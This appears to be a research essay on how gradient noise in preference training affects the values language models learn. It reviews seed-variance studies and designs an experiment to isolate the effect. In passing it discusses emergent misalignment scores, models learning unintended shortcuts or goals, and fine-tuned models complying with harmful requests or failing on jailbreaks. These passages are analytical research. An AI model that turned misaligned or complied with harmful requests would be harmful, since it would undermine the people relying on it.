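Gradient noise probably explains little of the disagreement in a later study, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). They first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference pairs with one reward head, an output layer that produces a score. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the model and trained all ten heads on the same data.

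The heads gave very different scores to the same response. Across the benchmark's preferred responses, the variance between heads ranged from about 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7 points). On the same scale, a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied between heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

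Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. But they added the ten losses together, so every head learned from the same batches in the same order. Under plain SGD with a small enough learning rate, training on these shared batches could not have moved the heads' weights further apart. Each head's loss is convex when the rest of the model is frozen, and a small gradient step on a convex loss never increases the distance between two sets of weights.

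The heads were trained with AdamW, which has no such guarantee, but their weights could not have moved far. With a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and followed a cosine decay, 2,060 updates would move each weight by about 0.01 at most. Random starting weights for a layer this size often have a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. The heads could therefore have learned a common rule while keeping much of their initial disagreement.

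*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) deliberately preserves this kind of disagreement. It also trains several reward heads on a frozen language model, and it penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting point so that the heads don't all converge on one solution. Their disagreement is useful as a measure of uncertainty, but we can learn little from it about the noise in a batch.

### Seed spread after DPO

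In the closest measurement of values after DPO, results varied little between seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on political survey questions. Each training answer was the one most Democrats or most Republicans gave, and the two kinds were mixed in 11 proportions. Among the models' answers that matched either group's, they measured the share that matched the Democrats'.

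They repeated the training with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the LoRA matrices and, for GRPO, the sampled answers. The typical standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points, was:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
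| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

By comparison, changing the data from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers moved the Llama model's score from 0% to 99% after supervised fine-tuning. Scores varied more across seeds with GRPO than with DPO in all three models, though only slightly more in Llama. GRPO's larger spread may come from the randomness added by sampling the answers.

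The models had trained on reworded versions of the test questions, so these numbers don't measure seed spread out of distribution. Liu and colleagues give no seed results for questions that the training data did not cover. DPO also strongly amplified whichever side had the majority in the data. This may partly explain the low spread, because a model that already gives one side's answer to nearly every question has little room to vary.

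Runs can also agree because they all learned the same unintended rule. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, more Democratic training data usually made the models' answers less Democratic. The models had apparently learned to choose certain option numbers, in addition to or instead of certain opinions.

Refusals of harmful requests were also stable. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small language models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Changing only the order of the data left the pattern of refusals almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.984), whereas changing the pretraining seed reduced the correlation to 0.811. Data order still accounted for about 19% of the variation in the overall rate at which models failed to refuse.

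Like the reward-model experiment, this suggests that chance matters more in pretraining than in preference training. But this isn't a general rule, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which the fine-tuning seed added more disagreement on ordinary language tasks than the pretraining seed did.

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware. After fine-tuning, the new models' refusals matched those of the original about as poorly as if the seed had been different. Presumably, tiny differences in how the computers did the calculations grew during training. These differences changed the model's behaviour even though there is no obvious reason they would favour one value over another.

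Most other seed comparisons for preference training measure ability or response quality. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), three SimPO runs averaged a win rate of 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), five DPO runs trained a model to describe its internal activations, and the improvement was much larger than the variation between seeds.

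Two runs with similar overall scores can differ more on some types of question. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct a sequence of physical events. Two runs of KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on sequences of four events, and both scored 14.5% on sequences of six. There were only 200 four-event questions, so part of that gap could be chance in the choice of questions. Still, a test of values should report a separate score for cases where values conflict, because a large difference there could otherwise go unnoticed.

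### Seeds that change the rule

Older experiments outside preference training found much larger effects. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer.

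Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples that required recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies seemed to rely on whether the two sentences shared the same words, a shortcut that usually worked on the training data. Performance was reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so the seed mattered mostly where the training data didn't determine which rule to learn.

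*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies using the shortcut and those using sentence structure lie in separate basins of the loss. Training therefore seems to diverge between runs rather than follow a single golden path, at least for three passes of supervised fine-tuning. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not predict which of their own BERT copies would fail on such examples, so chance can lead training to different solutions without consistently favouring the flatter ones. This might also help explain why some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with another.

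*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most of 100 agents preferred the gem, which suggests that they had learned to seek yellow. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed.

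Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agents' choices could be explained more simply by which colour channel they used to find the line than by some agents valuing shape and others colour. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones. Agents that had learned to find the line through the green channel seemed to prefer the green line, while those that used the red channel preferred the gem. In a simpler version of the maze, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its apparent preference between colour and shape.

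The same mistake is possible with language models. If a model trained with one seed gives the blunt, honest answer and a model trained with another gives the polite one, the underlying difference may be something else, such as how long their answers tend to be. A study would need several kinds of test to identify the difference.

Studies with few seeds can also miss rare outcomes. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. These seeds also changed the whole network's initial weights and the training mazes, so they introduced more randomness than the seed in a typical DPO run does.

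### Spread and average can change separately

A large spread across seeds shows that the data don't fully determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that more gradient noise would shift the average in a particular direction. The spread can change greatly while the average stays about the same. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with a version that made smaller changes where the ten reward heads disagreed. The modified version cut the variance between runs from 0.076 to 0.012, while average reward went from 0.31 to 0.34, a difference well within chance. This experiment changed the training objective instead of the noise level, but changing the noise could also alter the spread without moving the average much.

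A small spread between seeds doesn't rule out a systematic shift either. In the earlier example with Adam, 1,000 updates at batch size 1 would raise the honesty weight by about 400 times the learning rate, with a standard deviation between seeds of 29 times the learning rate. With the full gradient, the weight would rise by 1,000 times the learning rate in every run. Someone who compared only the noisy runs would see that they nearly agreed, but couldn't tell that noise had cut the weight's growth by more than half.

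## Do noisy estimates and noisy labels act like small batches?

Researchers can change the noise in preference training at a fixed batch size. With some models, they can only estimate the probability of a response, and a better estimate makes the gradient less noisy. Preference datasets also contain wrong labels, and researchers can add more. All these changes should affect a model's values in similar ways if only the amount of noise matters, but they also differ in how they affect the average gradient.

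### Three errors on the same pair

Errors from batch sampling average to zero in the gradient at any fixed setting of the weights. Errors in a pair's scaled margin z generally don't, because they pass through the sigmoid before reaching the gradient. Suppose the true margin is 1, so the pair's multiplier σ(−z) is 0.27, but the algorithm's estimate of the margin is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The estimate is correct on average, with a variance of 1, but the two possible multipliers are 0.50 and 0.12, which average 0.31 rather than 0.27. The average of log σ(z) also changes, from −0.31 to −0.41.

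For any small estimation error with variance V, the averages are approximately

average log σ = log σ(z) − (V/2) σ(z)σ(−z)

average multiplier = σ(−z) + (V/2) σ(z)σ(−z) (2σ(z) − 1)

With z = 1 and V = 1, the changes are −0.10 and +0.05.

Wrong labels change what the loss rewards. If a fraction ε of otherwise similar pairs have the wrong label, those pairs push in the opposite direction with multiplier σ(z). The average push towards the better response is then σ(−z) − ε. The three errors compare as follows:

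| True margin z | Average push with batch sampling only | With estimates off by 1 either way | With 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.027 | −0.082 |

A larger batch doesn't correct the effects of noisy estimates or wrong labels. Noisy estimates make training push for longer on pairs the model already fits well, and less strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly. Wrong labels weaken the push on every pair and eventually reverse it.

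Noisy estimates have a second effect if V depends on the weights. The average loss then contains an extra term, (V/2)σ(z)σ(−z), so training also favours weights that make the estimates less variable. DPO with exact probabilities doesn't have this implicit regularization.

### Why diffusion language models need estimates

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. A diffusion language model can fill in the hidden words of the same response in many orders, so computing the exact probability is impractical.

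In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted DPO to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. They replaced each response's log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it. To compute the estimate, their method hides a random number of words, adds up the model's log-probabilities for them and scales the total to the full length of the response. If it hides 50 words out of 100, it doubles the total. If it hides only one, it multiplies that word's log-probability by 100, so the estimate is −10 for an easy word with a log-probability of −0.1 and −300 for a hard one with −3.

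The DPO loss needs four such estimates per pair, because both the model and the reference model must score both responses. For a batch of m pairs, Zhu and colleagues divide the variance of the estimated loss into two parts:

variance = (data variance + estimator variance) / m

Data variance comes from the choice of pairs, and estimator variance from the choice of hidden words. The estimated loss also has a bias that does not depend on m. The paper proves that this bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated margin, and that the estimator variance is at most four times the margin's variance. The limit on the bias is loose, since a variance of 1 allows a bias of 1, ten times the value in the worked example. The paper also shows that the curvature of log σ never exceeds ¼, which implies a tighter limit of V/8, where V is the variance of the estimated margin.

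LLaDA 1.5's method, variance-reduced preference optimization, has three steps. The first is to average over more random maskings of each response. Doubling the number of maskings halves the variance but takes more computation. LLaDA 1.5 used eight maskings per response.

The second step is to draw a new number of hidden words for every masking. Let V₁ be the variance due to how many words are hidden and V₂ the variance due to which ones. The average over four maskings has a variance of V₁ + V₂/4 if they all hide the same number of words, and (V₁ + V₂)/4 if each number is drawn independently. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) found that most of the variance came from how many words were hidden, so this step should help considerably.

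The third step is to hide the same words when the model and the reference model score a response. Suppose each of their estimates has a variance of 100. The difference between two independent estimates would have a variance of 200, but if shared maskings give the estimates a correlation of 0.99, that variance falls to 2. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the difference is zero. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the same technique for reinforcement learning. Sharing maskings makes the multiplier more accurate but doesn't reduce the noise in the bracketed part of the gradient, because the frozen reference model doesn't contribute to that part.

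### Less estimation noise, same preference pairs

LLaDA 1.5 was trained on 350,000 preference pairs in one pass, with a batch size of 64, or about 5,470 updates. To test their three steps, Zhu and colleagues varied the maskings while keeping the data and the objective the same:

| Maskings per response | Variance of margin | Gradient variance from masking | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
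|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4, all hiding the same number of words | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4, with two different numbers | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4, with four numbers | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8, with eight numbers | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4, with four numbers, not shared with the reference | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

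With shared maskings, mathematics scores rose steadily as the variance fell. The 3.2-point gap between one masking and eight equals about 42 of the 1,319 test questions. The paper gives one score per setting, so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

In the last row, without sharing, the variance of the margin was about 1,000 times as high, yet the mathematics score fell by less than a point and the chat score was the highest of all. With so much variance, the estimated margin would often have the wrong sign, and the average multiplier would stay near ½ however well the model fitted a pair. This large bias apparently did little harm on most tests, although one coding score fell from 51.2 to 47.0. The gradient variance, which rose only about fourfold, is a better guide to the mathematics scores than the margin variance.

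Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate maskings may expose the model to more varied data. They note that their method directly improves optimization rather than generalization. They tested the model on mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat, so their results can't show whether estimation noise changed its values.

The paper highlights LLaDA 1.5's gains over a model that had no preference training, so these gains don't isolate the effect of lower variance. The score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K (mathematics) and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard (chat). Preference training with a single masking reached 80.1 and 13.5. Lower variance therefore accounts for at most 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K and 0.8 of the 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

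### When the labels are wrong

For a single update, random labelling errors act much like a smaller batch. At the start of DPO every pair's multiplier is ½, so a wrong label reverses the pair's gradient without changing its size. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the average gradient halves in length but keeps its direction. When noise dominates, the simple noise scale roughly quadruples, so the update has about the same noise-to-signal ratio as one on a quarter as many correctly labelled pairs.

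Noisy labels act less like small batches as training continues, because further passes repeat the same errors. Wrong labels also change the margin at which training should stop. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.1.

Im and Li (2025) analyse the early part of such training in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They represent each prompt by the model's internal features, treated as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Prompts cluster around one of two directions, depending on which of two opposite answers they call for. A random fraction ε of the labels is wrong. They model training as following the full gradient in infinitely small steps for a limited time, so the analysis includes no batch noise.

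Im and Li prove that if the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough pairs, errors on new prompts from the same clusters stay close to zero until almost half the labels are wrong. When the clusters are less distinct, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. A dataset with 25% wrong labels would need about 4 times as many pairs as one with no errors, and a dataset with 40% would need about 25 times as many. The 25% rate is realistic, since Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, is noisy.

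They tested the theory by training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and two related losses. The data concerned behaviours such as "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades". They reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaged ten runs at each rate. The two answers were about 3.6 times as far apart in the model's features for acausal trades as for safety precautions. As predicted, accuracy on safety precautions began to fall, nearly linearly, at a lower rate of reversed labels than accuracy on acausal trades did.

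The results also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model separated the answers further and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both behaviours. Of the studies that varied estimation noise, labels or reinforcement-learning batches, this one comes closest to measuring values. But its test questions concerned the same behaviour as the training data, so the results don't show what the models would do out of distribution.

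Raters' mistakes can also favour one value over another if they are not random. Suppose that in 100 pairs the honest response should always win. It is also the more polite response in 80 of them, and the less polite one in the other 20. If we count one push per pair, the labels push honesty up by 100 and politeness up by 80 − 20 = 60. Now reverse ten labels:

| Where the ten errors fall | Push towards honesty | Push towards politeness |
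|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all pairs | 80 | 48 |
| Only where honesty and politeness conflict | 80 | 80 |

Random label errors leave the ratio between the two values unchanged, but the same number of errors in only the difficult pairs removes honesty's advantage. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average error rate when the rate varies from pair to pair. This seems right only if the rate is unrelated to what the pair contains.

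### When other examples in the batch affect the push

Batch sampling can also change the average gradient if an algorithm uses the rest of the batch to decide how much weight to give each response. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of KTO for diffusion models. It subtracts the batch's average score from each response's score before applying the sigmoid, which reduces the noise from random masking. At a batch size of 1, the difference would always be zero, so every response would get the maximum weight, however well the model had learned it. In larger batches, responses with scores far from the average get less weight.

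GRPO has a similar feature, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. The average update towards honesty is proportional to the expected standard deviation within a group. On prompts where half the model's answers are honest, that standard deviation is 0.50 in very large groups and 0.40 in groups of four. Where only 10% are honest, it is 0.30 and 0.15. Small groups therefore slow learning most where honest answers are rare, partly because many small groups contain none.

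This is a calculation, and the experiments measured ability rather than honesty. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested groups of 4 to 128 responses, keeping the total number of responses fixed. In one set of experiments, accuracy on new mathematics problems usually rose as group size increased to 32, then fell. With a fixed total, larger groups improve the estimate for each prompt but cover fewer prompts.

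Other studies found that group size had little effect over narrower ranges. In Li, Wang and colleagues' mathematics training, runs with the same total number of responses had similar learning curves whether they used more prompts or larger groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found the same for groups of 8 to 32. Its final method divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a smaller group shrinks each prompt's contribution to the gradient by roughly the same factor. Wei and colleagues found that, with a large batch, groups of 16 gave GRPO a gradient direction almost as good as that of the best group size they tried.

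### Batch size and transfer in reinforcement learning

The total batch size had a clearer effect on transfer. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using rewards for correct answers rather than preference data. Runs with small batches improved faster at first, but their scores on separate benchmarks later stagnated, even as they kept improving on held-out problems from the training dataset. Runs with larger batches avoided this stagnation. However, smaller batches also meant more updates for the same amount of data, and the runs made several passes over the same problems, so overfitting could explain the result without any direct effect of noise.

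Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, report numbers for a similar pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions and state its confidence, rewarding it for being more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Their measure ranks the answers by confidence and averages the error rate as it includes less and less confident answers, so lower is better:

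| Prompts × responses per update | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar mathematics | Other unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 48 × 32 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 × 32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 48 × 16 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 16 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Training improved the model on unfamiliar mathematics when each update used 48 prompts, but made it worse than before training when each used 32. Both batch sizes gave identical results on familiar questions. Luo, Wu and colleagues suspect that forgetting caused the decline, because the smaller batch required 50% more updates over the same data and they used no KL penalty.

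Noise alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Halving the number of responses per prompt from 32 to 16, with 32 prompts in each batch, should have added noise, yet the result on mathematics improved from 0.49 to 0.39 (lower is better). Changing the batch also changes the rewards, which depend on how an answer's confidence ranks among all the responses in the update. Each setting has only one score, so an unusual run could account for part of the pattern. The measure is somewhat related to honesty, since an honest model should express less confidence when it is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't test whether the model would choose honesty over another value.

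One study, *AsyncWebRL* (2026), looked at agents' behavior as well as their scores. It trained web agents with GRPO at batch sizes of 32 and 128, keeping the learning rate and other settings the same. The run with the smaller batch learned faster early on and fluctuated more, but both runs reached a test reward of about 0.40 after around ten hours. In both, the agents came to take fewer steps per task, write more at each step and vary their actions less. A fourfold change in batch size therefore didn't change the main habits they learned, at least on this task.

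## What experiment would isolate the effect of noise?

A conclusive experiment would train many copies of one model on preference pairs that fit two values equally well, vary only the gradient noise between copies, and test each copy on prompts where the values conflict. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but researchers have already built most of what it requires.

### Pairs that fit both values

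As in the honesty and politeness example, the preferred response in every training pair should be better on both values, and the test should make the two values conflict. When Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote prompts on this principle, they first asked crowdworkers to rate the surface features, so they could favour features where neither version seemed clearly better.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did something similar for DPO in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). For each of 49 values, they collected 4,000 pairs from six public preference datasets, choosing pairs in which one response was clearly closer to that value. They trained a separate model on each set and tested the models on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values favor different actions. A noise experiment could use similar scenarios, but it would need training pairs in which the same response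 is closer to both values.

Apart from the intended difference, nothing should reliably separate the two responses in a pair. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) requires this of DPO data and warns that overall balance isn't enough. If the preferred answer is longer in every medical pair and shorter in every coding pair, length may not predict which answer is preferred across the whole dataset, even though it does so perfectly within each topic.

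The pairs also need to differ in how strongly they push each value, because noise can't change the balance if every pair pushes both values equally. Suppose every pair pushes politeness by 1, while half push honesty by 0.2 and half by 1.8, so the average push is the same for both values. In the simple model of Adam with one weight per value, full gradients raise both equally fast, but at batch size 1 honesty rises only 78% as fast as politeness. A second dataset should swap the roles, with steady pushes for honesty and uneven ones for politeness. The shift should then change direction if noise favours whichever value has steadier support, but not if noise just makes models more polite.

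An inexpensive pilot could use the cheese preferences from Li, Wichers and colleagues, who have published data from their experiment. However, they tested the liking for affordable things and the liking for American things on different questions, so the pilot would need questions where the two conflict, such as a choice between a cheap import and an expensive American product.

### Four ways to change the noise

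Each practical way of changing the noise also changes something else:

| Method | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Change the batch size but keep the number of updates | How many pairs the model sees, or how often it sees each one |
| Change the learning rate | How far each step overshoots, and the number of updates if total training stays the same |
| Add noise to large-batch gradients | The shape of the noise |
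| Reduce the variance at a fixed batch size | Which directions are noisy, and sometimes the average gradient |

The learning rate is the hardest to interpret, because larger steps can change behaviour even without noise. Adam's scaling rule is more useful as a check, since runs that follow it should give the same results.

Ordinary DPO has no estimation error to reduce, but researchers could reduce the gradient variance by balancing each batch. If half the pairs mainly concern honesty and half mainly concern politeness, a random batch of eight can contain from zero to eight of each kind, while a balanced batch always contains four of each. Balancing leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes only the noise caused by the mix varying from batch to batch. That is the part of the noise most likely to matter, but a null result would not rule out effects from the rest.

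### Putting the noise back

The best design combines batch size with added noise. All runs start from the same model, use the same β and make 281 updates, as in one DPO pass over 9,000 pairs at batch size 32. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Pairs per update | Noise variance | Different pairs seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch | 128 | 1 | 36,000 |
| Small batch | 8 | 16 | 2,250 |
| Large batch with added noise | 128 | 16 | 36,000 |

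The third group is the control that tests whether noise is the cause. If noise makes the small-batch runs favour politeness, adding the same noise to large-batch runs should make them favour it too. If the noise-added runs still behave like ordinary large-batch runs, the cause is probably something else about small batches, such as the smaller number of pairs.

For DPO, an easy way to add noise is to multiply each pair's loss by a random number that averages 1, redrawn at every update. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed this method for supervised learning in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*. To make a batch of B pairs as noisy as a batch of b, the random numbers need a variance of about B/b − 1. Making a batch of 128 as noisy as a batch of 8 therefore requires a variance of 15, or a standard deviation of 3.9. About 40% of the multipliers are then negative, so the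 model briefly trains against the preference in those pairs, but the average gradient stays the same.

This noise comes from the pairs' own gradients, so it is strongest in the same directions as small-batch noise. Noise of equal strength on every weight is a poor substitute in theory, and in *A Walk with SGD* (2018), adding even a small amount of it to the full gradient made both training and generalization worse. The noise must be added before Adam rescales the gradient, because that rescaling is one way noise could change the balance between values.

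Supervised experiments suggest that the control can work. In *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (2019), runs with batch sizes of 256 and 512, plus added noise to match a batch size of 128, had test accuracy similar to runs at 128. Wu, Hu and colleagues also used added noise to make a large-batch image classifier generalize as well as a small-batch one. But they tuned the amount of noise for the best accuracy instead of matching it to the small-batch noise, so their result shows only that some amount of added noise helps.

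Matched noise may not reproduce a small batch exactly. In *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, Mori and Ueda (2020) increased the noise with the same kind of weighted sum of two batch gradients that Malladi and colleagues used. Weights of α and 1 − α multiply the variance by α² + (1 − α)². Mori and Ueda trained image classifiers with Adam and stopped every run at the same training loss. In all three networks, the best large-batch setting with added noise beat the best small-batch setting without it by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. They suspect that small batches do slightly worse because their noise is less Gaussian. A DPO experiment could use both methods of adding noise to test whether the shape of the noise distribution matters.

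*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In training that adds noise to protect privacy, smaller batches sometimes reached a lower loss than larger ones at the same ratio of added noise to batch size.

The batch sizes of 8 and 128 would suit a simple noise scale of around 32 pairs. If both sizes were far below the noise scale, the experiment could miss a real effect, because in the simple model of Adam, once noise dominates, a larger batch speeds up honesty and politeness by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Researchers should therefore measure the noise scale first. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* does this for pretraining with batches of 1 and 64, averaging the estimates of noise and signal over 4,096 batches before dividing noise by signal.

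### Matching the loss and the distance

Every group makes the same number of updates, but with Adam the noisy runs will probably end with a higher training loss, because noise shortens Adam's average step. Researchers could use pilot runs with separate seeds to find a learning rate at which the noisy groups' final training loss matches that of the other groups. The small-batch and noise-added groups should share that rate, and researchers would need to report the noise level again, since the new rate changes it. They should compute the loss on a fixed sample of training pairs with the random multipliers switched off.

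Matching the KL divergence from the starting model requires a second adjustment, such as a small extra penalty on that divergence. The study should report results with and without this penalty, because matching the divergence could hide a real effect of noise.

### How many runs?

Suppose the large-batch runs choose the polite, dishonest answer on 10% of conflict prompts, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. If the rate has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level requires

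n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 / 5)² ≈ 16 runs per group

In the last bracket, the first 5 is the spread across seeds and the second is the change to detect. A correction for small samples raises the required number of runs per group to 17. Because the ratio of spread to change is squared, detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 63 runs per group.

The assumed spread is plausible but uncertain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated supervised fine-tuning with five seeds for each combination of two models and two harmless datasets. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A range of 9 percentage points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

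DPO results on familiar tasks vary less across seeds. Three seeds in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gave accuracies of 71.6%, 71.9% and 72.7%, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But results are most likely to differ between seeds on conflict prompts, so planning for a standard deviation of 5 points seems sensible.

More test prompts can't replace more seeds, because they only measure the same trained models more precisely. For n runs with m prompts each,

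variance of a group's average = ( s² + p(1 − p)/m ) / n

where s is the seed spread and p is the rate of the unwanted answer. More prompts shrink only the second term. The following table divides 16,000 answers per group in different ways, using a rate of 12.5%:

| Runs per group | Prompts per run | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3.6 points |
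| 16 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 64 | 250 | 1.0 point |

With one run per group, the standard error is larger than the 5-point change, however many prompts the researchers use.

Published confidence intervals can hide this problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items. For one model, their interval for the average increase in misaligned behaviour was narrow, from 0.213 to 0.225 on a scale where 1 is the worst. But they used one seed per combination, and they note that the interval leaves out variation between seeds.

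A change in the spread across seeds is harder to detect. With 16 runs per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting it only if the standard deviation roughly doubles.

### Measurement error

Scores can also vary between repeated tests of the same model. Fraser and colleagues ran one benchmark five times on the same fine-tuned model, sampling its words with some randomness, and the scores differed enough that a single test could be misleading. They recommend changing one variable at a time and repeating both the training and the test.

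The choice of judge can matter even more. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of responses for emergent misalignment with different judges and rules for borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, a wider gap than the 5-point change this experiment is meant to detect. Every group therefore needs the same judge and the same rules, fixed in advance.

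Even then, a judge's errors can look like an effect of noise if they depend on the style of the answers. Suppose a judge misses 15% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10% of answers are dishonest, the measured rate is 13%. If noise makes answers shorter, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of short honest answers, the measured rate rises to 17.5% with no change in honesty. One safeguard is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers of equal length, which requires no judge. A sample of freely written answers could then show whether the model's behaviour matches those probabilities.

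Emergent misalignment would be a less suitable outcome, because its standard score can count responses that aren't broad misalignment. The usual method asks a model a few open questions and counts coherent answers that a judge rates as badly aligned. One question asks how to make money quickly, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice may simply give more of it. That study counts an answer only if it also falls outside the training topic. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes answers that contain code or recipes when the training data did.

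Some of the measured misalignment may also have little to do with harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unusual data. By the standard score, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A noise experiment would therefore need control runs on harmless data at every noise level.

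A single score can also miss changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination, and excluded test items on the training topic. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the standard eight questions but had become more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical standard scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Noise could therefore change which harmful behaviours a model learns without changing its overall score.

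### Which result would support which answer?

The three candidate answers predict different results. To help tell them apart, researchers could continue every run for the same number of low-noise updates after the main test, then test each run again.

| Candidate answer | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise selects different solutions | At equal loss, the small-batch and noise-added runs favour the same value more than the large-batch runs do, and the gap remains after the low-noise updates |
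| Noise hardly matters in a single pass | At equal loss, all groups have similar averages, though the noisy runs may vary more between seeds, and any gap fades after the low-noise updates |
| Only the amount of training matters | The groups differ after equal numbers of updates without tuning, but the gap disappears at equal loss |

Adam's rescaling could cause a lasting gap, as could flatness. A fourth group of runs could test for the rescaling effect by using noisy gradients to compute √v, the number Adam divides by, and ordinary large-batch gradients for everything else. If these runs favoured politeness as much as the small-batch runs did, the rescaling would be enough to explain the shift without random movement of the weights.

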